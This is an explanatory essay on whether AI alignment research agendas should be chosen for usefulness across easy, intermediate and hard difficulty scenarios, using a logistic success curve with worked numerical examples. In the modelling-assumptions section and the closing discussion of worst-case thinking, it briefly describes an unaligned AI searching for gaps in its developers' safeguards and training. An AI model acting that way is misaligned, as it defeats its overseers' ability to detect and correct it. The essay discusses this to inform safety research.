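# Whether a Research Agenda in AI Alignment Should Be Chosen Because It Helps at Every Level of Difficulty

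## What it means for a research agenda to help in every scenario

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably act as its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers pursue it through research agendas, which are sustained lines of research with a shared method and goal. Two examples are interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Laboratories and funders have to choose among agendas before anyone knows how hard alignment will be.

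One response is to favour agendas that would be useful whether the problem proves easy or hard. Robustness here describes an agenda, not an AI system. A broad agenda helps somewhat at every level of difficulty, while a specialist agenda helps mainly at one. Whether breadth is a good reason to choose an agenda depends first on what the levels are and what "help" means at each.

### Why estimates of difficulty differ

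In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) traces the main difficulty to generalisation. Developers train a system in some situations and use it in others, and they cannot be sure the values they taught will carry over. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Researchers disagree about how much the improvement in current models proves, though few deny the improvement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic than ever because simple changes to training had almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour in the company's tests. He added that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand what the models produced. His colleague Evan Hubinger made the same point with more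 worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). When people can check a model's work, they can find and correct its faults. People lose that check when a system is smarter than they are, so success so far is what one would expect whether alignment is easy or hard. The check is already weakening in places. By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning to see what they were doing.

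People also disagree about whether developers will get second chances. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher who thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He does not expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist, fears developers will have too little time to learn this way.

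Leike wants to align only a system about as good as human researchers at alignment research, which can then work on aligning its more capable successors. Hubinger supports that plan but doubts that it avoids the hard parts of alignment, since aligning the automated researcher may already require solving some of them.

Published risk figures reflect more than the difficulty of alignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard the world tries. The figures also describe different outcomes. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

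Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale for comparing views of alignment's difficulty, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famously hard question in the theory of computation) and impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) adds rough labour estimates. Steam engine safety took some 15,000–30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. Language models produced the paper's estimates at the author's request, so only the orders of magnitude deserve any weight. P versus NP has had perhaps 3,000–6,000 person-years, far fewer than Apollo, but it sits higher on the scale because it may need a new kind of idea, which more money and staff would not guarantee. "Harder" can therefore mean that alignment needs more of the same work, or that the present work does not add up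 to a solution at all. An agenda that helps in the first case may be worth nothing in the second.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

A difficulty scenario is one possibility for how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range of difficulty into three scenarios and describes what the company would do in each.

In the *optimistic* scenario, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely enough to align advanced AI. Anthropic had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training, and its Constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies much of that feedback from written principles. The main dangers are misuse, the effects of automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic said its work would matter much less in this scenario. The work would speed up the beneficial uses of AI, and the company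 might turn to helping policymakers with the remaining risks.

In the *intermediate* scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. The company included a wide range of cases in this scenario. It thought improving methods like Constitutional AI would achieve a lot in the easier cases, and that the most promising approach in the harder ones was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a network into algorithms that people can understand.

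In the *pessimistic* scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and people must not build very advanced AI. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work and to raise the alarm. For a "near-pessimistic" scenario, Anthropic suggested directing collective effort to safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. It warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. The company therefore said it would act as if it might be in a bad scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

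Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. The statement dates from 8 March 2023, and the copy on the company's website in July 2026 carried no note of a revision. Within the company, Leike has since grown more hopeful, while Hubinger still holds a view close to the wide spread that Olah attributed to Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable false. This is consistent with the pessimistic scenario, in which people could still avoid disaster by not building the system. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* treats the 2023 text as a commitment to act as if the pessimistic scenario might hold, and argues that Anthropic's leaders have since sounded far more confident than that.

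Sammy Martin divided the range more finely in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). The first nine levels are defined by what would suffice to align an AI powerful enough to transform the world. At level 1 nothing special is necessary. Human feedback is enough at level 2, and Constitutional AI at level 3. Levels 4 to 6 call for scalable oversight, alone at level 4, with AI research assistance at level 5 and with advanced interpretability at level 6. Level 7 requires experiments on potentially catastrophic systems, level 8 a theory worked out in advance, and level 9 an alternative to deep learning. At level 10 alignment is impossible in principle. The order is Martin's judgement, and the steps are not equal. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, groups the levels as easy (1–3), medium (4–7) and hard (8–10).

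### Hard and unsolvable scenarios

Martin's top group and the pessimistic end of Anthropic's range both combine very hard problems with impossible ones. Choosing research requires separating them, because better research can raise the chance of success when success is unlikely but possible. If the problem is unsolvable, no technique works, and only a decision not to build the system helps.

Even very pessimistic researchers often mean the first. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the problem was too difficult for the people then facing it, but he said it was not impossible in principle. He thought people could probably solve it if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

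An agenda can still be useful in a scenario where alignment is unsolvable. Although the research cannot produce an aligned system, it can produce evidence that nobody should try to build one, which does good only if governments and companies act on it. So when someone claims that an agenda helps "even in the worst case", it is fair to ask which worst case they mean, and whether the help is a better technique or a more convincing warning.

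An invented example, with no claim to be a forecast, makes the rest easier to follow. It leaves the unsolvable scenario aside.

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Chance of success without further work |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 99% |
| Intermediate | 40% | 50% |
| Hard | 30% | 1% |

The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 99% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 1%, or 50%. The 99% may be too high. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that developers could still fail at an easy problem in quite obvious ways. If so, there is useful work to do even in the easy scenario.

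### Three claims about robustness

People who praise robustness can mean any of three things.

- **Universal help:** each agenda should help in every scenario.
- **Coverage:** the portfolio, meaning the whole set of agendas that an organisation or field pursues, should contain something useful for every scenario.
- **No harm:** no agenda should make things worse in any scenario.

Universal help is by far the most demanding requirement. If every agenda in a portfolio meets it, coverage and no harm follow, but the reverse does not hold. In the invented example, three specialist agendas, one for each scenario, would together cover every scenario, though none would help in all of them. A portfolio in which every agenda raises the 50% and leaves the other two figures unchanged would do no harm, but it would not help if alignment turned out to be hard.

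A portfolio can cover every scenario even if one of its agendas does harm in some of them. An agenda might raise the 50% to 55% but cut the 99% to 97%, and the portfolio could still contain other work for the easy scenario. Martin also warns that strategies necessary in an easy scenario can be dangerous in a hard one.

In 2023, Anthropic described its plan as a "portfolio approach" that would cover a range of scenarios rather than bet on a single one. It expected different parts of the portfolio to matter in different scenarios. If alignment proved tractable, its work on training methods might have the most impact. The harder the problem, the more Anthropic would depend on research that looks for flaws in those methods. It called mechanistic interpretability, the agenda that people now most often defend as useful in every scenario, a "big, risky bet".

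In one passage, Anthropic does come close to describing work that helps in every scenario. It named two goals, better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways of telling how safe they are, and described a use for each in all three scenarios. Even the techniques' failure would be useful as a sign that the problem is insoluble. But nearly every alignment agenda serves one of these goals, so requiring an agenda to help in every scenario doesn't help anyone choose between interpretability and scalable oversight.

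The company did not promise that its research would be harmless in every scenario. It acknowledged that safety work on the most capable models could speed the arrival of dangerous technology, and called this a difficult trade-off.

Anthropic also expected the effect of safety research to vary by scenario. It thought the effect would be outsized in intermediate scenarios, while research would make little difference to the risk in pessimistic ones. This is close to the rival view that effort should go wherever it changes the outcome most. On that view, an agenda should be judged by its marginal value, which is the change in the chance of a good outcome from one more unit of effort. In the invented example, no agenda can add more than one percentage point in the easy scenario, so being useful there is only a weak reason to choose an agenda. A broad agenda may have several weak reasons like this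 in its favor without being decisive in any scenario.

People who hold the rival view disagree about which scenarios research should target. Some favour intermediate scenarios, where success and failure are both plausible, and others favour hard ones. Hubinger expects developers to cope if alignment only requires training away faults they can easily detect, so he wants research to focus on the parts of the problem that current methods do not address. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris argues that planning for the worst can be sensible, partly because an unaligned AI will probably find any harmful option its human reviewers have missed.

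Defenders of breadth reasonably reply that this targeting relies on probabilities nobody knows. If an organisation puts all its effort into the intermediate scenario and alignment turns out to be hard, its specialist work may help very little, while broad work would have helped at least somewhat. But broad work achieves less whenever a specialist agenda would do more in the scenario where effort matters most. An organisation therefore has to decide how much of that effect, if any, to give up so that each of its agendas helps in every scenario.

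## Where one more unit of effort changes the outcome most

To estimate how much effect it gives up for breadth, an organisation needs a way to compare how much its work helps in different scenarios. The case for concentrating effort relies on the logistic success curve, which is S-shaped and relates progress on alignment to the chance of success. The curve is flat at both ends and steepest where the chance of success is 50%, so the same advance can raise that chance a lot in one scenario and hardly at all in another.

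### Odds and percentage points

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the curve in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an imaginary conversation about computer security. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods on their own in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to deal with security once a prototype works. Amber wants Coral, a security expert, to give him a few tips, and says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good.

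Coral replies that a bit more hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding ten percentage points. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Coral would feel differently about a project that started with a 15% chance, because the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that chance to 47%.

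Yudkowsky offers no data for the curve, and Coral claims only that success "often" follows one. But we would expect a similar curve if alignment succeeds once progress passes some threshold and nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. More progress then helps most where the threshold is most likely to be. If the uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the chance of success follows exactly this curve.

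The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A 99% chance means odds of 99 and log-odds of about 4.6, and a 1% chance means log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.1, while adding 1.0 multiplies them by about 2.7. On the logistic curve, the log-odds equal progress minus difficulty, which makes the chance of success, S:

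S = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − progress))

A given amount of progress therefore adds the same log-odds from any starting point, so people who disagree about difficulty can agree about the size of an advance. An advance that adds 0.7 to the log-odds would raise an optimist's estimate from 80% to 89% and a pessimist's from 1% to 2%.

The slope of the curve converts log-odds back into percentage points. Since the log-odds are ln S − ln(1 − S), a small increase dS in the chance of success raises them by dS/S + dS/(1 − S), which simplifies to dS / [S(1 − S)]. Rearranging gives:

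increase in the chance of success ≈ S(1 − S) × log-odds added

S and 1 − S add up to 1, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So S(1 − S) peaks when S is 50%, where it is 0.25. At 1% and 99% it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, because at 1% there is hardly any chance of success to multiply and at 99% there is hardly any chance of failure left to remove.

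| Chance of success before | S(1 − S) | Chance after adding 0.1 log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 15% | 0.1275 | 16.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 85% | 0.1275 | 86.2% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.09% | 0.09 |

The middle of the curve is fairly wide. Research at 15% or 85% still has about half the effect it has at 50%, so the argument for the middle does not depend on finding an exactly balanced scenario.

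### An agenda's expected value

The slope gives the gain in one scenario. Since nobody knows which scenario is the real one, each gain counts only in proportion to its scenario's probability. Success may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. The expected value of an agenda is therefore the sum, over all scenarios, of:

probability × value at stake × S(1 − S) × log-odds added

The value at stake in a scenario is how much better success would be than failure. If this value is 1 in every scenario, the sum is the change in the overall chance of success.

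Only the log-odds added depend on the agenda. An organisation can therefore multiply the other three terms together once for each scenario and use the results as weights to compare all the agendas it might fund.

The log-odds must be those that one more unit of effort would add, which can differ greatly from the average over past effort. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* gave the alignment field as a whole a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work might matter, and divided this by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, so an extra researcher contributes less than the average one. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the curve. Below 50%, the curve gets steeper as it rises, so if every researcher added the same log-odds, later ones would raise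 the probability more. The commenter must be assuming that later researchers add much less to the log-odds, perhaps because earlier ones took the most promising problems.

### What the shared example shows

In the invented example, the chances of success without further work are 99%, 50% and 1%, and the value at stake is 1 in each case. The weights are as follows.

| Scenario | Probability | S(1 − S) | Weight |
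|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.0099 | 0.003 |
| Intermediate | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.0099 | 0.003 |

The weights add up to about 0.106. A broad agenda that adds 0.1 log-odds in every scenario therefore raises the overall chance of success by 1.06 percentage points. The intermediate scenario accounts for 94% of that gain, and the easy and hard scenarios contribute about 0.03 points each.

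| Agenda | Log-odds added | Gain in overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.1 in every scenario | 1.06 points |
| Intermediate specialist | 0.2 in the intermediate scenario | 1.99 points |
| Weaker intermediate specialist | 0.106 in the intermediate scenario | 1.06 points |
| Hard specialist | 1.0 in the hard scenario | 0.50 points |

A specialist agenda that is twice as strong as the broad one in the intermediate scenario, but useless in the other two, gains almost twice as much. A specialist needs to add only 0.106 in the intermediate scenario to match the broad agenda. On these numbers, being useful in the easy and hard scenarios as well is worth about as much as being 6% stronger in the intermediate one, so breadth is little more than a tiebreaker between agendas that are otherwise about equal.

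The hard specialist adds ten times as many log-odds in the hard scenario as the broad agenda adds in any scenario, but it raises the overall chance of success less than half as much. It raises the chance of success in the hard scenario from 1% to 2.7%, and that scenario has a probability of only 30%. To match the stronger intermediate specialist, it would have to raise that 1% to about 7.6%. These figures assume that the hard specialist reliably adds 1.0 to the log-odds. A small chance of an enormous breakthrough needs a separate calculation.

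Tripling the value at stake in the hard scenario would raise the value of the hard specialist's gain to about 1.5 points, more than the broad agenda's 1.12 but less than the stronger intermediate specialist's 1.99. The hard scenario's weight would rise to about 0.009, less than a tenth of the intermediate scenario's.

The overall chance of failure is 50%, of which 29.7 percentage points come from the hard scenario, 20 from the intermediate one and 0.3 from the easy one. The hard scenario therefore accounts for 59% of the catastrophes, but it supplies only about 3% of the broad agenda's gain, because the gain depends on how much effort reduces the chance of catastrophe rather than on how high that chance is. Deciding not to build the system might prevent many of the failures in the hard scenario, but the formula leaves this out because it measures only the odds that a system, once built, turns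 out aligned.

The slope should be calculated for each scenario and then averaged, not calculated from the overall chance of success. In the example, the overall chance is 50%, and S(1 − S) at 50% is 0.25, which would imply a gain of 2.5 points for the broad agenda. The actual gain is 1.06 points, because the 50% is an average over scenarios, two of which are on the flat parts of the curve. If the easy and hard scenarios each had a probability of 50% and there were no intermediate one, the overall chance would still be 50%, but the broad agenda would gain only 0.1 points, because success would depend mostly on which scenario was true, and research could do little about that.

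Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* separates these two kinds of uncertainty in asking whether a civilisation that survives will go on to flourish. In its thought experiment, many copies of today's civilisation start from slightly different conditions, and some fraction of the survivors flourish. People can be unsure what that fraction is, but the fraction itself is the guide to how much effort can achieve. Similarly, someone who gives alignment a 50% chance of success might mean that the outcome is finely balanced, or that they cannot tell whether success is nearly assured or nearly hopeless. Research is on the steep part of the curve only if the outcome is finely balanced.

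### Why optimists and pessimists should aim at the same place

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris uses the curve to advise researchers on what to work on. He supposes that humanity's chance of avoiding doom is a logistic function of the gap between alignment progress and the difficulty of the problem. Given a choice between a project that helps where the chance of doom is 50% and others that help where it is 1% or 99%, he would usually pick the first. So someone who thinks doom is less likely than not should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is more likely than not should work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

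Two more invented cases use the same three chances of success. An optimist thinks the easy scenario is 80% likely, the intermediate one 15% and the hard one 5%, which gives an overall chance of success of about 87%. A pessimist who swaps the probabilities of the easy and hard scenarios gets about 13%. In both cases, the intermediate scenario supplies 82% of a broad agenda's gain. To find most of the gain, the optimist therefore has to look at a harder scenario than the one they think most likely, and the pessimist at an easier one.

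Shlegeris thinks that many prominent alignment researchers put the risk well below 50% but concentrate on surprisingly bad scenarios for roughly this reason. He finds the same reasoning among people who work on catastrophic biological risks. This focus can make optimists sound pessimistic. If a critic calls such a scenario far-fetched, an optimist can agree that it is unlikely and still say that their work will make the most difference there. A researcher who thinks the scenario is likely has to defend that prediction instead.

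Ryan Kidd gave a similar reason for a grant in September 2024. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, which links to Shlegeris's essay, explains a $25,000 donation to PIBBSS, an organisation that mainly supports basic research. Kidd thought some of that research was unlikely to pay off, but might be critical if plans to use AI for alignment research failed or if sudden jumps in AI capability proved more likely than Kidd expected. Kidd also thought it might matter if very capable AI took longer than expected to arrive, which would not be a worst case.

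The formula supports such a grant only up to a point. Under it, an optimist should look at scenarios that are worse than expected, but only until the chance of success is near 50%. In harder scenarios the slope falls again, and a small improvement changes the outcome as little when the chance of success is 1% as when it is 99%. The formula would therefore support Kidd's choice if success in those scenarios were difficult but still realistic. If they were close to hopeless, the grant would need a different justification, such as the chance of a large breakthrough.

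People who think we are near the top of the curve may decide to leave the field. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Leaving is sensible if the chance of success is 99% in every scenario that matters, since adding 0.1 to the log-odds would then raise that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But this reasoning applies only to additional work, so it doesn't show that everyone already doing alignment research could stop without harm.

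Holden Karnofsky used the same curve in 2023 to argue against despair. In *Success without dignity*, he said that humanity was not stuck at the bottom of it. Events could go many different ways, so humanity was on the part of the curve where extra effort was most valuable, and luck might be enough to avoid an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky agree about the shape of the curve but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about where the world is on it.

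### Moving a 20% chance to 30%

Anthropic gave this kind of reasoning as one basis for its priorities. Soon after the company published its three scenarios in March 2023, a reader asked how it was preparing for the near-pessimistic ones. Olah replied that a good part of its research addressed pessimistic scenarios, but that for the moment it was in some ways more invested in optimistic ones, because researchers could easily "grab probability mass" there. For instance, a piece of work might be expected to raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. He considered such work the most efficient use of extra effort at the time.

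Raising the chance of success from 20% to 30% adds about 0.54 log-odds. The same advance would raise a 1% chance to 1.7% and a 99% chance to 99.4%, so it gains ten points here only because it starts on the steep part of the curve. A world where success has a 20% chance is of intermediate but fairly high difficulty, much harder than the easy scenario in the shared example. Olah calls these worlds "relatively optimistic", but a few lines later describes the work as aimed at medium difficulty.

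In the same reply, Olah declined to give an official probability distribution for Anthropic, but thought that opinion averaged over the company was close to an even spread across the scenarios, since no real evidence favoured any of them. If the scenarios are equally likely, the choice between them depends instead on the slope, the value at stake and how many log-odds the available work would add.

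Olah's figures were an illustration, not an estimate of any project's effect. Olah also gave two other reasons for the company's choice. Trying the obvious methods teaches researchers a lot, and later methods build on them. Pessimistic scenarios also often involve simple safety techniques that appear to work and then fail, and researchers can't study that failure experimentally until they have the techniques. These reasons would matter somewhat even if the curve were a straight line, so Anthropic's priorities in 2023 are not clean evidence that the formula is a good guide. Olah also said explicitly in the reply that Anthropic was not telling everyone to work on scenarios of medium difficulty.

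More recent writing makes similar arguments without the logistic curve. *Different senses of alignment by default* arranges views from "alignment is guaranteed" to "alignment is nearly impossible" and asks which worlds are most "affectable", meaning that human choices make the most difference there. At the hopeful end, market pressure and ordinary caution will probably be enough. At the other end, little helps except restricting AI development, which is very hard to arrange. In the worlds between, alignment needs special effort, and that effort is likely to succeed. The essay argues that these middle worlds are the most affectable and can dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks them less than 50% likely.

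Its formula multiplies the probability of a world by the value of an intervention there and by the intervention's tractability. This is close to the formula above, except that tractability replaces two terms, S(1 − S) and the log-odds added. Keeping those terms separate is useful because work can be intractable for different reasons. It might make no progress, or it might make real progress in a scenario so hopeless or so safe that the outcome barely changes. More talented researchers might help with the first problem but would do much less about the second, where the curve is flat.

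Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts scenarios by political will instead of difficulty. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, rising to 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt wants most effort to go to Plans C and D. Under Plan C, a leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem, and under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power.

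The recommendation resembles the argument for the middle of the curve, but it does not follow from the slope alone. S(1 − S) is about 0.07 under Plan A and 0.19 under Plan E, so a fixed number of log-odds would do far more good under Plan E. But safety research probably adds few log-odds when almost nobody is willing to use it. Greenblatt's priority for Plan E is therefore to increase political will.

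### What the model assumes

The formula assumes a smooth curve, but Shlegeris's essay gives a reason to doubt that. An unaligned AI will look for a way through whatever safeguards its developers have set up. Shlegeris thinks the developers make little progress if they remove only some of the strategies it could use to get through training. Suppose there are five such strategies and the AI will find any that remains. Almost all of the benefit then comes from blocking the last one.

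Shlegeris contrasts this with the training process, which is not an adversary working to produce a dangerous model. The risk there depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training might produce. If half of them are aligned, developers have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, and work that makes dangerous models rarer raises that chance in proportion. A smooth curve describes this progress quite well. It can also describe the contest with an unaligned AI if developers do not know how many strategies the AI has left, since each one they block might be the last, but not if they know that several are still open.

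The exact shape of the distribution matters less than its smoothness. If uncertainty about the threshold were normally distributed rather than logistic, one unit of progress would raise the probability about 15 times as much at 50% as at 1%, instead of 25 times. Progress would still help far more in the intermediate scenario of the shared example than in the others.

The formula also assumes small gains, because it treats a short stretch of the curve as a straight line. This hardly matters at 50%, where the intermediate specialist adds 0.2 and the straight line gives 2.00 points instead of the curve's 1.99. For the hard specialist, which adds 1.0, the straight line gives 0.30 points when the correct figure is 0.50. The formula therefore undervalues large advances that start near the bottom of the curve, though in this case not by enough to change the ranking.

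Small gains can also add up enough to change the ranking of scenarios. If years of general progress added 3 log-odds in every scenario of the shared example, the chance of success would be about 95% in the intermediate scenario and 17% in the hard one. The hard scenario's weight would then be more than twice the intermediate scenario's. Olah predicted a similar shift in 2023, with Anthropic having more projects for pessimistic scenarios as it made progress on the optimistic ones. A field that follows the formula should keep moving towards harder scenarios as long as its work succeeds, so a 2023 estimate of the best target may be out of date.

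Finally, the curve represents difficulty as a single quantity and assumes that progress is all of one kind, so researchers can keep adding to it until they have enough. But a harder problem on Olah's scale, which runs from steam engines to P versus NP, may need a different kind of idea. In that case, more of the present work would add no log-odds, however steep the curve. The formula can allow for this because the log-odds added can vary by scenario, but someone has to estimate them for each agenda in each scenario. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about those estimates, which can't be derived from the curve.

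The outcome also depends on things other than alignment. In the comments on *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a reader pointed out that the difficulty of what people need aligned AI to do may depend more on whether new technology favours attack or defence. The post's author agreed that this was crucial and said they had written the post as if everything else stayed fixed. Time matters too. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10–20% done and, given the pace of AI development, not on track to finish in time. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. Research speeds up progress along the curve, and a delay gives the same researchers longer to make that progress. An organisation that uses the formula only to compare research agendas will never consider a delay, even where it would add more log-odds than any of them.

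## The case for working on the hardest scenarios

The logistic curve is nearly flat where success has a 1% chance, so the formula gives the hard scenario very little weight. Many alignment researchers work on it anyway, and some say they do so because most of the catastrophes happen there. John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He expects humanity to survive in worlds where this works for alignment, so he wants research to focus on the worlds where it doesn't.

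This shows where the failures are, but not where research would prevent them. Justifying work on the hard scenario requires explaining why research there would achieve more than the slope suggests. A single breakthrough might be enough to get past the flat part of the curve. A solution to the hard problem might also solve the easier ones. And hard problems may take so long that researchers have to start before they know whether they will need the answer.

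### Why a breakthrough beats steady progress

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of adding 5 log-odds in the hard scenario and otherwise adds nothing. Five log-odds multiply the odds by about 148, so a breakthrough would raise the chance of success in that scenario from 1% to 60%. Multiplying this 59-point increase by the 10% chance of a breakthrough and the scenario's 30% probability gives an expected gain of 1.77 percentage points overall. A second agenda makes the same average progress by reliably adding 0.5 log-odds. It raises the chance of success in the hard scenario from 1% to 1.64%, for an overall gain of only 0.19 points.

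The long shot gains about nine times as much because the curve is convex below 50%, so it gets steeper as progress increases. The first of the five log-odds raises the chance of success from 1% to 2.7%, while the fifth, in the steep part that the steady agenda never reaches, raises it from 36% to 60%. Above 50% the curve flattens, and the ranking reverses. In the intermediate scenario, the long shot would gain 1.97 points and the steady agenda 4.90.

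A breakthrough also has to be the right size. All four agendas below add 0.5 log-odds on average in the hard scenario.

| Log-odds added if the agenda succeeds | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of success in the hard scenario afterwards | Gain in overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.6% | 0.19 points |
| 2 | 25% | 6.9% | 0.45 points |
| 5 | 10% | 60% | 1.77 points |
| 10 | 5% | 99.6% | 1.48 points |

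An advance of 2 log-odds leaves the hard scenario close to hopeless, and an advance of 10 is more than anyone needs. The argument therefore applies only to research that could come close to solving the problem.

The long shot's value depends almost entirely on its assumed 10% chance of a breakthrough. At 10%, it gains 1.77 points, more than the broad agenda (1.06) and slightly less than the stronger intermediate specialist (1.99). It would need an 11% chance to match that specialist. With a 1% chance, it would gain 0.18 points, no better than steady work.

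### Where a figure like 10% could come from

Past attempts to solve alignment are weak evidence of how likely a new one is to succeed. A reader who commented on MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with original approaches to solving alignment. None has solved it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that all 10 to 20 would fail would be 12–35%. If each had a 1% chance, that probability would be 82–90%. The record therefore favours the lower figure, but not by enough to rule out the higher one. Some of the attempts are also unfinished, and the commenter thought that many of these people came from similar intellectual backgrounds, so their failures may not be independent.

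Splitting the figure in two makes it easier to defend, because a critic could then say which of the two numbers is wrong. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), asks whether an agenda would solve a large part of the problem if it achieved its stated goals, and separately whether it is likely to achieve them. He thinks Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes the first test. Its central idea is that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people could learn to recognise the concepts of even a very alien mind. Soares expects the agenda to fail because he doubts a key hypothesis. Someone more hopeful might give it a 20% chance of reaching its goals and a 50% chance that this would be enough, for an overall chance of 10%.

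Soares also wrote that if people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas of this kind, he would start to think the odds might be good, even if he doubted each one. A hundred independent agendas with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and eleven have about a 10% chance. But if they all assume that a compact theory of minds exists, and it doesn't, they will all fail. A 10% chance is therefore more believable for a varied programme than for a single agenda, and an organisation should compare it with what spending the same money elsewhere would achieve.

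It also matters what the hard scenario's 1% means. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment theorist Paul Christiano advised people who think the situation looks doomed to try to maximise the log-odds of success. He thought this was a better way to benefit from lucky breaks than betting on one unlikely possibility. Someone who maximised average log-odds would be indifferent between the long shot and the steady agenda.

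Suppose the 1% reflects a 2% chance that the problem is finely balanced and a 98% chance that nothing helps. Steady work would then gain 0.07 points and the long shot 0.03, because effort matters only in worlds that are already at the middle of the curve. The case for breakthroughs depends on a hard scenario where success is far away but a big enough idea could achieve it.

### Solutions built for the worst case

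In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris compares some alignment research to cryptography. The inventors of public key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. They did not believe that someone was always listening, but a method that worked under this assumption would also work when the eavesdropper saw less. If they found no such method was possible, they would know to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way. A method that relies on the eavesdropper missing some messages, however, may fail against one who misses none.

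Shlegeris gives an example from alignment. Researchers who design certain training methods assume that they will have no interpretability tools. They expect to have some, but they want an alternative to relying on them.

If solutions carry over in this way, the long shot becomes a broad agenda. A 10% chance of adding 5 log-odds in every scenario gains 3.77 points, nearly twice as much as the stronger intermediate specialist. More than half of that gain comes from the intermediate scenario, so the best reason to work on the hard version of a problem may be that solving it would also solve the easier version. An agenda that could reliably add 0.5 log-odds in the intermediate scenario would still gain more, at 4.90 points.

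The hardest scenarios may have no solution to carry over to easier ones. Christiano points out that researchers in other fields often choose problems that seem just within reach, while people chose alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure it can be solved. Shlegeris would defend pessimistic assumptions only until someone convinced him that they made his problem impossible. That condition is sensible, but it may rarely lead anyone to stop, because years without success can persuade one researcher that a problem is impossible and leave another convinced that it needs more time.

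A solution can also come too late. Researchers who avoid convenient assumptions give up tools that might have produced an adequate answer sooner. Meanwhile, developers in the intermediate scenario will go ahead with ordinary methods, which may or may not work. If the general solution had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, its gain would fall from 3.77 points to 1.89, slightly less than the specialist's.

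Cost is a separate problem, because a company that believes alignment is easy will not pay much for protection against the hard case. Some researchers therefore look for "competitive" solutions, which would add little to the cost of building an unaligned system. Shlegeris describes this requirement as another pessimistic assumption, about whether the world will coordinate. Under this assumption, a method that could restrain a hostile AI, the worst technical case, would still fail if it made the AI ten times as expensive to run, because developers would not pay for it.

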